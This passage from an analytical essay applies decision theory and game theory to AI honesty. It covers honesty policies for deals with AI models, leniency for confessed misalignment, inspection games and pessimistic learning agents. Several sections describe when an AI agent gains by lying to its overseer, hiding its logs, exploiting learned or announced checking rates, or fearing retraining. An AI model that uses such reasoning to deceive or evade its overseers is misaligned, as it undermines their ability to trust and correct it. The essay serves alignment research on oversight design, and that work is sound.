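The compensation would be limited. Finnveden notes that a company could not hand over most of the world's resources to an AI that had given up a good chance of seizing them, and that an AI that cared only about the coming year would not value a payment made after that.

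In May 2026 Forethought published *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, in which Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton turn these ideas into a sample policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. MAGMA promises not to intentionally deceive its models with any statement placed between two "honesty tags". Only designated administrators may use the tags. The company logs each use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report every quarter. There are two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in early training data, so that models can read realistic discussions of the policy. If a model has to withstand every possible input, MAGMA may also test it with false tagged statements, but must first train it not to trust the tags.

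Outside the tags, MAGMA promises to ensure that the models it releases know the policy. Researchers may still create versions that don't know it, such as a model that believes another company made it. They may not make deceptive offers of cooperation to those versions, with a similar exception for testing. On compensation, MAGMA states only an intention in the draft and promises to keep the necessary data.

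According to both documents, the obstacle is that developers control most of what AI systems see and routinely lie to the systems to test them. Finnveden thinks some of these lies do little damage, such as planting false information about weapons, misleading a model about security measures or staging a fake opportunity to escape, because none of these looks much like a negotiation. He is more concerned about experiments that put models in many invented situations to learn how they behave. A model that expects such experiments may doubt any offer it receives. Pan told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, which is the disclosure that leniency is supposed to make safe.

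The sleeper-agents research included an experiment of this kind. In an appendix, Finnveden objects to it because the situation closely resembled one in which developers would want a model to trust them, and the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. He recommends against repeating such experiments without following through.

An honesty policy cannot fully remove the doubt, because a model learns about the policy through channels that the developer controls. Forethought notes that a model might wonder whether the policy it knows is just another lie in another experiment. It hopes that advanced models will be able to tell years of real public discussion from a forgery, or will think it unlikely that a company would bother to forge so much. It also considered keeping the tags secret and publishing a mathematical fingerprint that a model could check them against, but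 the model would need outside software to make the comparison, and the developer could tamper with that software.

These measures could persuade an agent that weighs probabilities, and perhaps one that follows maxmin expected utility, since each makes a false promise less likely or more expensive. They would not persuade a maximin agent that still thinks a forgery is possible. The draft also leaves open how the company could change the policy, although it says a real policy should settle this. Until that is settled, an agent has to allow for the possibility that the company will drop the policy after the agent confesses.

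At least one current model has accepted an offer without that kind of certainty. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time and that the researchers donated the money as promised. Offering money made no more difference than offering to let it raise its objection with Fish, who works on model welfare. But Finnveden points out that the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. An agent that feared retraining and demanded certainty would have refused. Pan thinks Claude might also have refused if it had suspected a test and expected the developers to retrain or retire it for its answer.

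### Whether leniency invites misconduct

Making confession safer may also encourage misconduct. The same objection arises in competition law, where authorities reduce the fines of companies that report their own price-fixing. Motta and Polo (1999), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, show that a company has more reason to join a cartel if it expects to escape with a small fine. If a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, Transformer suggests, an AI could even scheme in order to sell the evidence.

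In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority can reduce the penalty for offenders who confess without weakening deterrence. It sets that penalty equal to the certain loss that the offender would mind exactly as much as the risk of staying silent. Suppose an agent that maximises expected value would gain 50 from misconduct and lose 100 if caught, and the probability of detection is 0.6. Its expected loss is 60, so it does not misbehave. If the penalty for confessing is only 30, it misbehaves, confesses and comes out 20 ahead. If the penalty is 60, confessing leaves it no better off than staying silent, so deterrence is unchanged. The authority also spends less, because it does not have to investigate people who have already confessed.

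By the same principle, an overseer can be lenient with a worst-case reasoner and give up little deterrence. A maximin agent treats a possible loss of 100 as if it were certain, so it would confess for a guaranteed penalty of 99, which still deters any misconduct worth less than 99. An expected-value maximiser that puts the chance of detection at 2 per cent would confess only if the penalty were 2 or less. The more pessimistic the agent, the smaller the discount it needs for confessing and the less deterrence the overseer gives up. But a maximin agent has to be certain of the discount, and for the reasons above it may never be.

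Motta and Polo find that leniency for companies that confess can also help an authority that lacks the resources to prevent cartels, because it makes existing ones more likely to break up. The authority still has to convict enough silent companies to make confession attractive, which leaves less effort for general monitoring.

Leniency may deter misconduct directly when several parties are involved. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment on cartels that offered immunity to the first member to report. High fines then deterred people strongly even when the authority had no chance of detecting the cartel by itself, mainly because members feared that their partners would report them. Copies of an AI system that considered deceiving an overseer together could face a similar risk. A copy that reasoned from the worst case would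 have to allow for another copy confessing, even if it was sure that the overseer would never find out unaided.

The objection is weakest against leniency for the forbidden goal. A company chooses to join a cartel, but an AI may have acquired its goal in training without choosing it, and a promise not to punish it for admitting the goal does not reward any earlier act. Paying AIs to cooperate is harder to defend. Finnveden notes that if developers pay each AI as much as it takes to get it to cooperate, the most ruthless AIs will receive the most, and an AI might try to make its own preferences more aggressive to be paid more.

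## Whether fear of detection leads to openness or concealment

The fourth premise is that a worst-case reasoner avoids exposure through honest conduct that an overseer can check. But an agent that fears exposure could instead try to leave nothing for the overseer to find. Three simple models help show which it will do: an overseer that makes mistakes, a poker game with three cards, and a game between an inspector and someone who may break the rules.

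### Punishing honest agents by mistake

Suppose the software-testing agent truthfully reports that a one-line change made a program fifty times faster. The overseer finds this incredible, concludes that the agent faked the measurement, and punishes it. The agent ends up with −100 instead of 10. Let *f* be the probability that this happens to an honest agent, and let *p* again be the probability that the overseer detects a lie. The expected values are:

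- honesty: 10(1 − *f*) − 100*f* = 10 − 110*f*
- lying: 100 − 200*p*

Honesty is better only if *p* is above 0.45 + 0.55*f*. The threshold is 0.45 when *f* is zero and 0.56 when *f* is 0.2. If the overseer accuses honest agents as often as it catches liars, *f* equals *p* and lying is better by 90(1 − *p*). Honesty is then never better, and the two options are equal only when the overseer punishes everybody.

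An agent that follows maxmin expected utility may lie even if it doesn't believe the two rates are equal. It values honesty at the highest false-accusation rate *f* it considers possible, and lying at the highest detection rate *p*. If both ranges go up to 0.6, honesty is worth −56 and lying −20, so the agent lies, even if honest agents would fare much better at most of the rates it considers. Under maximin over outcomes, any chance of a false accusation makes the worst result of honesty −100, the same as for lying, so the rule no longer favours either.

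Economists who study law enforcement have analysed the same problem in courts. In the standard model, which Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, trace to Ivan Png's work in the 1980s, an offender keeps the gain from a crime but pays a fine if convicted. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a court punishes an innocent person and *e*<sub>2</sub> the chance that it acquits a guilty one. A person who cares only about average returns obeys the law if

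fine / gain > 1 / (1 − *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>).

The two errors therefore weaken deterrence equally. If each has a probability of 0.2, the fine has to be more than 1.67 times the gain. If their probabilities add up to 1, the court is as likely to convict an innocent person as a guilty one, and no fine is large enough to deter.

In the running example, missed lies weaken the incentive to be honest more than false accusations do, because a liar who is caught loses the prize as well as paying the penalty. An extra percentage point of missed lies makes lying worth 2 more, while an extra point of false accusations makes honesty worth only 1.1 less. But Rizzolli and Stanca show that if people are risk-averse, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more than acquitting the guilty does, since a fine hurts more when there is no stolen money to offset it. In their two laboratory experiments,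 where participants decided whether to steal from one another, both kinds of error led to more stealing, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility of theft constant, so a special dislike of unjust punishment does not seem to explain it.

This asymmetry is most extreme under maximin over outcomes. Missed lies don't weaken the agent's preference for honesty as long as the overseer might catch one, but any possibility of a false accusation removes that preference. A court that demands stronger evidence punishes fewer innocent people and acquits more guilty ones. The same trade would be excellent for the overseer of a maximin agent if it eliminated false accusations completely, but useless if it only made them rarer.

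Some mistaken punishments leave the incentive to be honest intact. Rizzolli and Stanca discuss an objection by Lando, who points out that a court may convict someone of a crime that another person committed, and that this can happen to people whether or not they commit crimes of their own. Suppose the overseer blames the agent for another program's lies with probability *e*, whatever the agent itself reports. The advantage of lying over honesty is then

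(90 − 200*p*)(1 − *e*),

where *p* is the chance that the overseer catches the agent's own lie. This still changes sign at 0.45. The incredible but true result is more damaging because a liar can avoid it by inventing something the overseer will find plausible.

### What the agent gains by showing its work

The agent cannot control how suspicious its overseer is, but it can make a truthful report easier to check. Suppose the highest detection probability it considers is 0.6, so that lying is worth −20, and the highest false-accusation rate it considers for a bare report is 0.4. Honesty is then worth 10 − 44 = −34, and the agent lies. If attaching the full log and the commands to reproduce the measurement lowers that rate to 0.05, honesty is worth 4.5, and the agent reports truthfully and includes the log. The agent switches from lying to honesty once the highest false-accusation rate falls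 below about 0.27.

The agent would give up as much as 24.5 to make its work checkable, the difference between 4.5 and the −20 from lying. An expected-value maximiser that has settled on honesty and estimates the risk of false accusation at 0.02 would give up no more than 2.2 to remove that risk. Pessimism can therefore make an agent unusually keen to be understood, which supports the fourth premise well.

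This only works if the evidence is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest agent. If a forged log would lower the highest detection probability from 0.6 to 0.4, lying with a forged log is worth 20 and beats honesty with a real one. If nobody can forge a log, and honest agents routinely attach them, the overseer can treat a missing log as suspicious. An agent that thinks that suspicion could raise the detection probability to 0.9 values lying without a log at −80.

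A maximin agent is again harder to satisfy because it needs evidence that rules out a mistake, such as a proof that a computer can verify and the overseer is certain to accept. Few reports about the world can be proved this way.

False accusations can also drive agents away from useful work, as Rizzolli and Stanca note about people facing judicial error. If the agent can turn down a job for a payoff of −10, as in the earlier examples, it will do so unless the highest false-accusation rate it considers is below about 0.18. Better evidence gives it a reason both to take the job and to tell the truth about it.

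### A poker game in which the safest play includes bluffing

In the model of the mistaken overseer, an honest agent always benefits when the overseer learns more about what it did, while poker players are in the opposite position. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces the game to a form small enough to solve completely, and in this version a player has to bluff to get the best guaranteed result.

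The pack contains three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each of the two players puts one unit into the pot and receives one card. The first player can bet another unit or pass. If the first player bets, the second can match the bet or fold, giving up the pot. If the first player passes, the second can also pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first must match the bet or fold. The winner gains two units if a bet was matched and one otherwise.

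Maximin in game theory usually allows a player to randomise. The player compares strategies by their average result against the most damaging opponent, so this is closer to maxmin expected utility than to maximin over outcomes. Kuhn found that exactly one strategy gives the second player the best guarantee. With a 3, the player always bets or matches a bet. With a 2, the player passes after a pass and matches a bet one time in three. With a 1, the player folds to any bet but bluffs one time in three after a pass. This strategy earns at least 1/18 of a unit per hand on average against any opponent.

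The rate of one in three comes from the first player's choice when holding a 2. The second player is then equally likely to hold a 1 or a 3. If the second player bets every 3 and one in three of the 1s, a quarter of the bets are bluffs. Matching a bet wins two units a quarter of the time and loses two units otherwise, for an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1. Folding also loses one unit, so the first player does equally well either way. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player would do better by folding every 2, and if the second player bluffed more often, by matching every bet.

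A second player who never bluffs can guarantee only −1/18, according to the payoffs in Kuhn's table. If this player bets after a pass, the opponent can infer from the honest bet that the card is a 3 and fold anything lower. The player then wins only the opening stake with the best card in the pack.

A player who followed maximin over outcomes would never bluff, because bluffing with a 1 can lose two units, while passing loses only one. For the same reason, this player would never match a bet with a 2. This version of the rule prevents every risky lie, but it is also the easiest to exploit, because an opponent who understood it could take an average of 1/6 of a unit per hand.

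Kuhn's first player has more freedom, because several strategies give the best guarantee. One of them involves no bluffing, but a player who adopts it must also pass with every 3 on the first round, and so give up truthful signals of a strong hand as well as false ones. If this player sometimes bet a 3 and never a 1, the bet would give the hand away.

### Whether a bluff is a lie

A bluff is not literally a lie under the definition used here, because a bet is not a statement. But the players could replace the bet with the words "I have the 3" without changing the payoffs. A player with a 1 who said this would be saying something false in order to be believed, and the optimal strategy would be to say it one time in three.

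A bluff can deceive an opponent who knows how often the player bluffs. After a bet, a first player who holds a 2 correctly puts the chance of a bluff at one in four, so on average the first player is not deceived. But when the second player holds a 1, the bet raises the first player's estimate of the chance that the second player holds a 3 from one half to three quarters. The bluff works because the opponent partly believes it, unlike a negotiating formula that everyone recites and nobody is expected to believe.

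Higher stakes can remove the need to bluff. Kuhn varied the size of the bet relative to the opening stake. When the bet is at least twice the opening stake, the second player can guarantee an even game without bluffing and cannot guarantee more by bluffing, because a bluff loses too much when the opponent matches it.

A fine from outside the game can have the same effect, but it matters who exposes the bluff. Suppose an overseer looks at all the cards after every hand and fines a player for each bluff. A successful bluff turns a loss of one unit into a win of one, a gain of two, so a fine of more than two stops a worst-case player from bluffing. If the overseer looks at only a random tenth of the hands, the fine has to be more than 20.

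Now suppose instead that a bluff comes to light only when the opponent matches the bet. With a fine of *c* units, where *c* is at least 1, the second player's best guarantee requires bluffing at a rate of

1 / (3(1 + *c*)).

A fine of 1 reduces the bluffing rate from one in three to one in six, and a fine of 9 reduces it to one in thirty. No fine reduces it to zero. An honest player does worst against an opponent who folds every 2, and that opponent never exposes a bluff, so an occasional bluff is never fined. If the opponent were known to call bets as often as Kuhn's solution recommends, even a tiny fine would stop all bluffing. Worst-case reasoning weakens this kind of deterrent because the player fears an opponent who folds as well as one who calls.

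### The inspection game

An overseer is usually more like an inspector than a poker opponent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In these games, one side has agreed to follow rules it has a reason to break, and the other can check only some of the time.

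The running example becomes an inspection game once the overseer has payoffs too. Suppose the overseer loses 5 if it checks an honest report, 60 if it misses a lie, and 15 if it catches one. The 15 includes both the check and repairing the damage. Assume that a check always exposes a lie.

| | Agent is honest | Agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | agent 10, overseer −5 | agent −100, overseer −15 |
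| Overseer does not check | agent 10, overseer 0 | agent 100, overseer −60 |

If the agent is certain to be honest, the overseer saves money by not checking. But if the overseer is certain not to check, the agent gains by lying, which gives the overseer a reason to check again. Both sides therefore randomise in the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Under the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the overseer checks 45 per cent of reports and the agent lies in 10 per cent of them. The average payoff is 10 for the agent and −6 for the overseer.

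Harsher punishment does not reduce lying in this equilibrium. As Rasmusen (2005) explains, each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. If the agent's payoff for a caught lie falls from −100 to −1,000, the overseer needs to check only about 8 per cent of reports to keep the agent indifferent. The agent still lies 10 per cent of the time, and the share of reports containing a successful lie rises from 5.5 to about 9.2 per cent. Lying becomes rarer only if the overseer has more to gain from catching it. If the overseer received 50 for each lie it caught, its payoff for a caught lie would rise from −15 to 35, and the agent would lie 5 per cent of the time.

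An agent that follows maximin always complies, whether or not it can randomise. Honesty gives it 10 whatever the overseer does, and any chance of lying lowers its average if the overseer checks. This caution doesn't reduce what it gets on average, because it would also average 10 in equilibrium.

Harsanyi, who considered maximin irrational as a general rule, defended it in games where equilibrium play brings the players no more than maximin does. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, cite his argument and a similar one by Robert Aumann, who found it hard to see why players in such games would use their equilibrium strategies. They also prove that in some games two maximin players both do better than they would in any equilibrium. The inspection example has a milder version of this result. An overseer that also followed maximin would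 check every report, because its worst result would then be −15 instead of −60. Facing an honest agent, it would get −5, compared with an average of −6 in equilibrium, and the agent would still get 10.

But an overseer that knows the agent always complies has a reason to stop checking, since each check lowers its payoff by 5 and never finds anything. At first this makes no difference, because a maximin agent stays honest as long as it thinks a check is possible. But if the agent can follow the overseer's reasoning and concludes that there will be no checks, it no longer counts exposure as a possible result. The worst result of a lie is then 100, so the agent lies.

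If the agent follows maximin over outcomes, the overseer can maintain that doubt and keep the agent honest by checking one report in a thousand, at an average cost of 0.005 per report. Checking this rarely in a visible pattern would not deter an agent that follows maxmin expected utility once it had learned the pattern.

### Announcing the checks in advance

Michael Maschler proposed another solution in the 1960s, when he studied inspectors who announce their plans in advance. Von Stengel describes an inspector who commits to a fixed probability of checking and decides each time with a roulette wheel or another device that the other side can verify. If the overseer in the example commits to checking 45 per cent of reports, the agent gains nothing by lying. At a slightly higher rate, honesty is strictly better, so the agent is always honest. The overseer's average loss then falls from 6 to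 about 2.25, even though it checks about as often as before.

The commitment has to bind the overseer. When the wheel lands on a check, the overseer would still prefer to skip it and save the 5, because it already knows that the report is honest. If the overseer can quietly ignore the wheel, and the agent realises this, they are back in the original game.

Although an agent's openness helps its overseer, an overseer that announces a low checking rate can make the agent less honest. An agent that considers detection probabilities from 0.02 to 0.6 is honest. If a credible overseer announces that it will check 30 per cent of reports, the agent replaces that range with a single probability, values the lie at 40, and tells it. An overseer that can check only 30 per cent of reports may therefore do better not to announce the figure.

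The agent should also not be able to tell how many checks have been used. Von Stengel studies inspectors who have a limited number of inspections and whose visits the other side can see. Suppose the overseer has one check for three reports, and a caught liar loses as much as a successful one gains. The best schedule checks the first report with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. If the overseer commits to this schedule, the agent reports honestly until the check is used and lies in every report after that. A maximin agent would do the same if it saw the check happen, but it would be honest in all three reports if the overseer could hide whether it had used the check.

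An announced policy can still work when there are false alarms, though they complicate it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who announces in advance which observations will trigger an alarm, a practice that, according to the paper, several international safeguards systems follow. Whether the inspected party complies depends on the rates of both false alarms and missed violations. In the model, a false alarm harms that party less than a detected violation does. If the two were equally harmful, and the payoffs were those of the running example, the condition for compliance would be the one derived earlier: the detection probability must be at least 0.45 plus 0.55 times the false-alarm rate. If an appeal let a wrongly accused agent recover half its loss, the 0.55 would fall to 0.275.

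A cheat can learn from a public test what to avoid. Avenhaus and Okada give the example of someone who wants to divert a fixed amount of material from a store and can spread the theft over several periods to make each loss less noticeable. The inspector therefore plans for the worst case, assuming that the thief will choose the plan least likely to trigger the alarm, and picks the test that does best against that plan.

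The same announcement helps an honest party learn what evidence to keep and which harmless actions look suspicious. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that in practice inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Two poker players have no such shared interest, since one wins whatever the other loses.

### Being checked and being exploited

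In both the inspection game and Kuhn's poker, the agent cannot rule out an unfavorable move by the other side, yet maximin leads to compliance in the first and bluffing in the second. In the inspection game, the agent receives 10 for an honest report whether or not the overseer looks, so the overseer cannot exploit its honesty. In poker, the value of an honest bet depends on the opponent's reply, and an opponent who knows the bet is honest can choose a better reply.

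An overseer could be dangerous in both ways. The log that protects the testing agent from a false accusation also shows how it does its work, and the overseer might use that to build a cheaper replacement. Suppose being replaced would leave the agent with −50. The table gives the worst expected value of each option when the chance of detecting a lie can be as high as 0.6 and the chance of a false accusation against a report with a log can be as high as 0.05.

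| What the agent considers possible | Honest, with log | Honest, no log | Lie | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation up to 0.4 without a log | 4.5 | −34 | −20 | honest and open |
| The same, and the overseer may exploit the log | −50 | −34 | −20 | lies |
| False accusation up to 0.2 without a log, and the overseer may exploit the log | −50 | −12 | −20 | honest but secretive |

The agent is equally pessimistic in all three rows, and its lie is equally likely to be discovered. Uncertainty about whether anyone will check favours openness, because an honest agent loses nothing if someone does. Treating the overseer as an opponent that will use whatever it learns favours concealment. The last row shows that an agent can tell the truth in its report and still conceal its reasons, which satisfies the first three premises but not the fourth.

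Worst-case rules do not determine which kind of overseer the agent should prepare for. John von Neumann developed maximin for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an agent that treats its dealings with people as such games will find reasons to hide things from them. But an agent can assume the worst about how carefully an overseer checks without assuming that the overseer wants it to lose. Most honest reports of a software bug, for example, help both sides because the overseer uses the details to fix the bug.

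An overseer can make its promise not to exploit the agent's log more believable by limiting what it does with the log. For example, it could send the log to an independent checker who reports only whether it supports the agent's claim and then deletes it. If the agent can verify this arrangement, it no longer has to consider the possibility of exploitation. The log is then worth 4.5 to the agent again, and the agent will attach it without being asked.

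## A pessimistic learner that avoids the first lie

The examples so far fix which detection probabilities an agent takes seriously, but a learning agent has to work them out from what it observes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter describe a pessimistic agent that does this cautiously, and prove that it will probably never be the first to do certain kinds of things. If lying is one of them, the agent will probably stay honest even when nobody checks what it says.

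### How the agent chooses

The agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it begins with a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

The agent takes models from this list, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns them exceeds β. It ignores the rest. It then applies maxmin expected utility to policies, which are complete plans of action. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any of the models it took, and it chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

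The running example fits this scheme if a caught lie brings 0, an honest report 0.55 and a successful lie 1. A lie is then worth 1 minus the detection probability, and the threshold is still 0.45. Suppose the agent has four world-models:

| World-model | Share of belief | Detection probability | Expected value of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| B | 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 10% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
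| D | 5% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

When β is 0.8, the agent only has to consider models A and B. The lie is worth at least 0.70 under both, so the agent lies. When β is 0.9, the agent must also consider C, which lowers the lie's worst-case value to 0.40, so it reports honestly.

A pessimistic agent seldom experiments, so it could miss good strategies. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to let the mentor act, the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, favouring the more probable ones, and calculates the value of following the mentor if both models were right. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

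### Why the agent does not go first

The precedent theorem concerns any event *E* that an action can complete, such as deleting a file from a backup server. Suppose *E* has never happened. The twin of the correct world-model is identical to it, except that reward drops to zero forever once *E* happens.

Until *E* happens, the true model and its twin make identical predictions, so if the twin started out *c* times as probable as the true model, it stays *c* times as probable whatever the agent observes. The agent assigns a total probability of less than 1 − β to the models it ignores, so it cannot ignore the twin while the twin's probability is above 1 − β.

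When the twin is among the top models, any policy that starts by causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise the mentor takes over, so the agent does not cause *E* in either case.

The remaining danger is a run of misleading observations that makes the true model look improbable and drags the twin down with it. Such runs are rare. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*. If the true model starts with probability *w*, the agent therefore avoids being the first to cause *E* with a probability of at least

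1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

If *c* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and β = 0.99999, the twin is safe unless the true model's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The chance of this hundredfold fall is at most 1 per cent, so the twin is safe with at least 99 per cent probability. That guarantee drops to 90 per cent when β is 0.9999 and disappears when β is 0.999.

This assurance lasts for the agent's whole life. It also covers all events whose *c* is at least 0.01 at once, because the same fall in the true model's probability is the only way it could fail for any of them. The designers therefore don't have to list the events they are worried about.

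Events that are harder to describe need a higher β. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its program, an event that takes ten more bits to describe has a *c* about a thousand times smaller, so 99 per cent assurance requires a β of about 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first lowers the required β. If observations from that period raise the true model's probability to 0.9, a β of 0.99991 is enough for the original event.

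A much lower β may be enough when a reassuring model is plausible in its own right. Cohen suggests this in his informal post about the agent that might seize a keyboard to control its own reward, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. In the table above, any β of at least 0.95 makes the agent consider model D, in which the overseer catches nine lies in ten. But evidence that the overseer is careless can push D out of the top set, though it can't count against the twin.

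### Applying the theorem to lying

Cohen and Hutter do not apply their theorem to lying, but the extension is simple. Let *E* be the event that the agent tells a lie. The twin is a world in which everything goes on as usual until the first lie, after which the agent never receives any reward again. The agent doesn't have to find this world likely, and in the worked example it initially gives the twin a probability of one in a thousand.

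The bound does not include the probability of detection. Suppose the agent has strong evidence that its overseer never reads the reports. That evidence supports the true model and the twin equally, because in both the overseer has read nothing so far, so the worst-case value of the lie stays at zero. The precedent theorem requires no examples of lies, whereas Cohen's later argument about lying assumed training data in which every lie had received the lowest reward.

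The theorem also helps support the premise that exposure must be worse than anything honesty can bring. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero. An honest report that loses the agent almost all its future reward is therefore still better than the zero reward the twin predicts, provided the agent's other top models do not also predict zero reward for honesty.

A pessimistic agent avoids its first lie because it has no precedent for lying, and it may well avoid its first confession for the same reason. Suppose it has deleted some test data and has never admitted a mistake. One altered model predicts zero reward after a first lie, and another predicts zero reward after a first confession. With a high enough β, lying and confessing therefore both have a worst-case value of zero. If the agent has often declined to answer without harm, it will probably decline again. If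 every option is new, the mentor decides what to do. If the mentor confesses on the agent's behalf, this creates a precedent, and the agent can learn how the overseer treats confessions.

Precedent can also preserve conduct that is easy to check in the same way. If every report so far has come with a full log, a report without one would be unprecedented, so the agent will keep attaching logs even if that takes extra work. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent wants to be checked, and if no report has ever included a log, the agent will hesitate to attach the first.

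### Which lies the theorem can cover

The twin has to recognise a lie to stop the reward, so a program must be able to decide from the record of actions, observations and rewards whether a lie has just occurred, within the time and memory limits that apply to the agent's world-models. A program can easily compare a report that all tests passed with a log that shows three failures.

A misleading truth is much harder to recognise. Suppose the agent skips the tests it expects to fail and reports, correctly, that all forty tests it ran passed. To classify this as deception, the program would have to predict what the engineer will conclude. Cohen's post acknowledges that taking an action that will eventually cause some outcome counts as an event, but one that may be too complex for the theorem to cover.

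Even an ordinary lie is not fully visible in the record, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the agent believes. A program could in principle reconstruct those beliefs, but only by running the agent's other world-models, which takes far more computation than any single model is allowed. The closest event a model can check for is a statement that contradicts the record, which can also be an honest mistake. If the mentor once misread a log and nothing bad followed, the event already has a precedent. A narrower event, such as contradicting a log that the agent opened a moment earlier, is less likely to have happened by accident but takes longer to describe, so it needs a higher β.

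The proof also builds the twin from the true model, so it requires one of the agent's world-models to be exactly right. An agent whose best model is nearly right might behave in much the same way, but the theorem does not cover it. The next section discusses the infra-Bayesian agent, which is meant for worlds that none of its hypotheses describes completely.

### After one unpunished lie

Suppose the mentor, standing in for the agent, reports that all the tests passed when three had failed. Nobody notices and the reward continues. The twin assigned this outcome zero probability, so the twin's own probability immediately drops to zero. The guarantee against lying then no longer holds, even though the mentor told the lie and the agent did not.

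The agent still has its estimate of how likely detection is, but the undetected lie lowers that too. In the table of four models, Bayes' rule cuts C's probability from 10 per cent to about 5. Models A and B now have a combined probability of 94 per cent, so an agent with β at 0.9, which had been honest because of C, will lie.

A punished lie also eliminates the twin, since real rewards never fall to exactly zero, but it provides evidence that lying lowers reward. In the same table, it would make C and D more probable.

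Some protection remains after the first lie. A second lie would still be a new event, and so would a first lie about a security flaw if the earlier lie was about test results. Each of these events has its own twin, but describing it takes longer than describing "a lie", so protecting against it requires a higher β.

### What the agent learns by being honest

As the agent gains experience, any model that keeps predicting worse than the true one loses probability and eventually drops out of the top set. The remaining models converge on the truth about what follows from the agent's own behaviour, but they may still be badly wrong about the results of actions it never takes. The twin, for example, correctly predicts everything that happens to an honest agent and is wrong only about what follows a lie.

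The agent therefore becomes less pessimistic about familiar conduct but stays pessimistic about lying, which makes false accusations less of a problem. If the agent has sent many honest reports and the overseer has wrongly punished 2 per cent of them, its top models will eventually all predict a rate of about 2 per cent, even if some started at 40 per cent. The agent uses expected values within each model, so a risk this small doesn't make honesty look ruinous.

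Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the chance that it defers falls towards zero. They give no limit for how long either takes.

However, the agent does not become a copy of the mentor. In the paper's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer who tests whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99 per cent sure that they do not. If β is high enough, the mentor's own flips will probably make the observer sure first, by chance, because the agent avoids being the first to cause that event. The mentor's flips then give the agent a precedent for causing it too.

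This matters for honesty because a mentor may word reports in several truthful ways. If half of the mentor's reports are frank and half are vague, and the vague ones earn more reward, the agent can drift towards vagueness without doing anything new.

The agent is designed to depart from its mentor sometimes, since an agent that only copied people could not improve on them. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use these. But the agent in the worked example had to be 99.999 per cent pessimistic. In the post, Cohen concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never become much better than a human. Cohen also calls the agent intractable and warns that practical approximations could lose the safety results.

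### Staying within what a mentor might do

A later paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), applies the same caution to predictions about the mentor. Its agent receives no reward and only imitates the mentor. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

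Suppose three models put the chance that the demonstrator sends a false report at 2, 1 and 0 per cent, and the chance of a true one at 98, 99 and 100 per cent. The imitator never sends the false report, sends the true one 98 per cent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the other 2 per cent of the time.

In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent it was replacing. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

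This approach can cover misleading truths, because Cohen and colleagues prove that any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, whether or not a program can recognise it. The bound is weak, though, and it requires the true demonstrator to be among the models. The designers must also set the imitator's level of caution by estimating how probable that model was at the start. Finally, the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. This last condition fails if an overseer audits machines more closely than people.

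Developers commonly use a looser form of imitation when they train language models, rewarding the model for good answers but penalising it for straying from a base model that predicts human text. The usual measure of straying is KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the base model to make each choice, averaged over the trained model's choices. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty may not restrain a capable agent. Under a limit of 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the agent can do something every time that the base model would do only once in 22,000 times, such as tell a lie.

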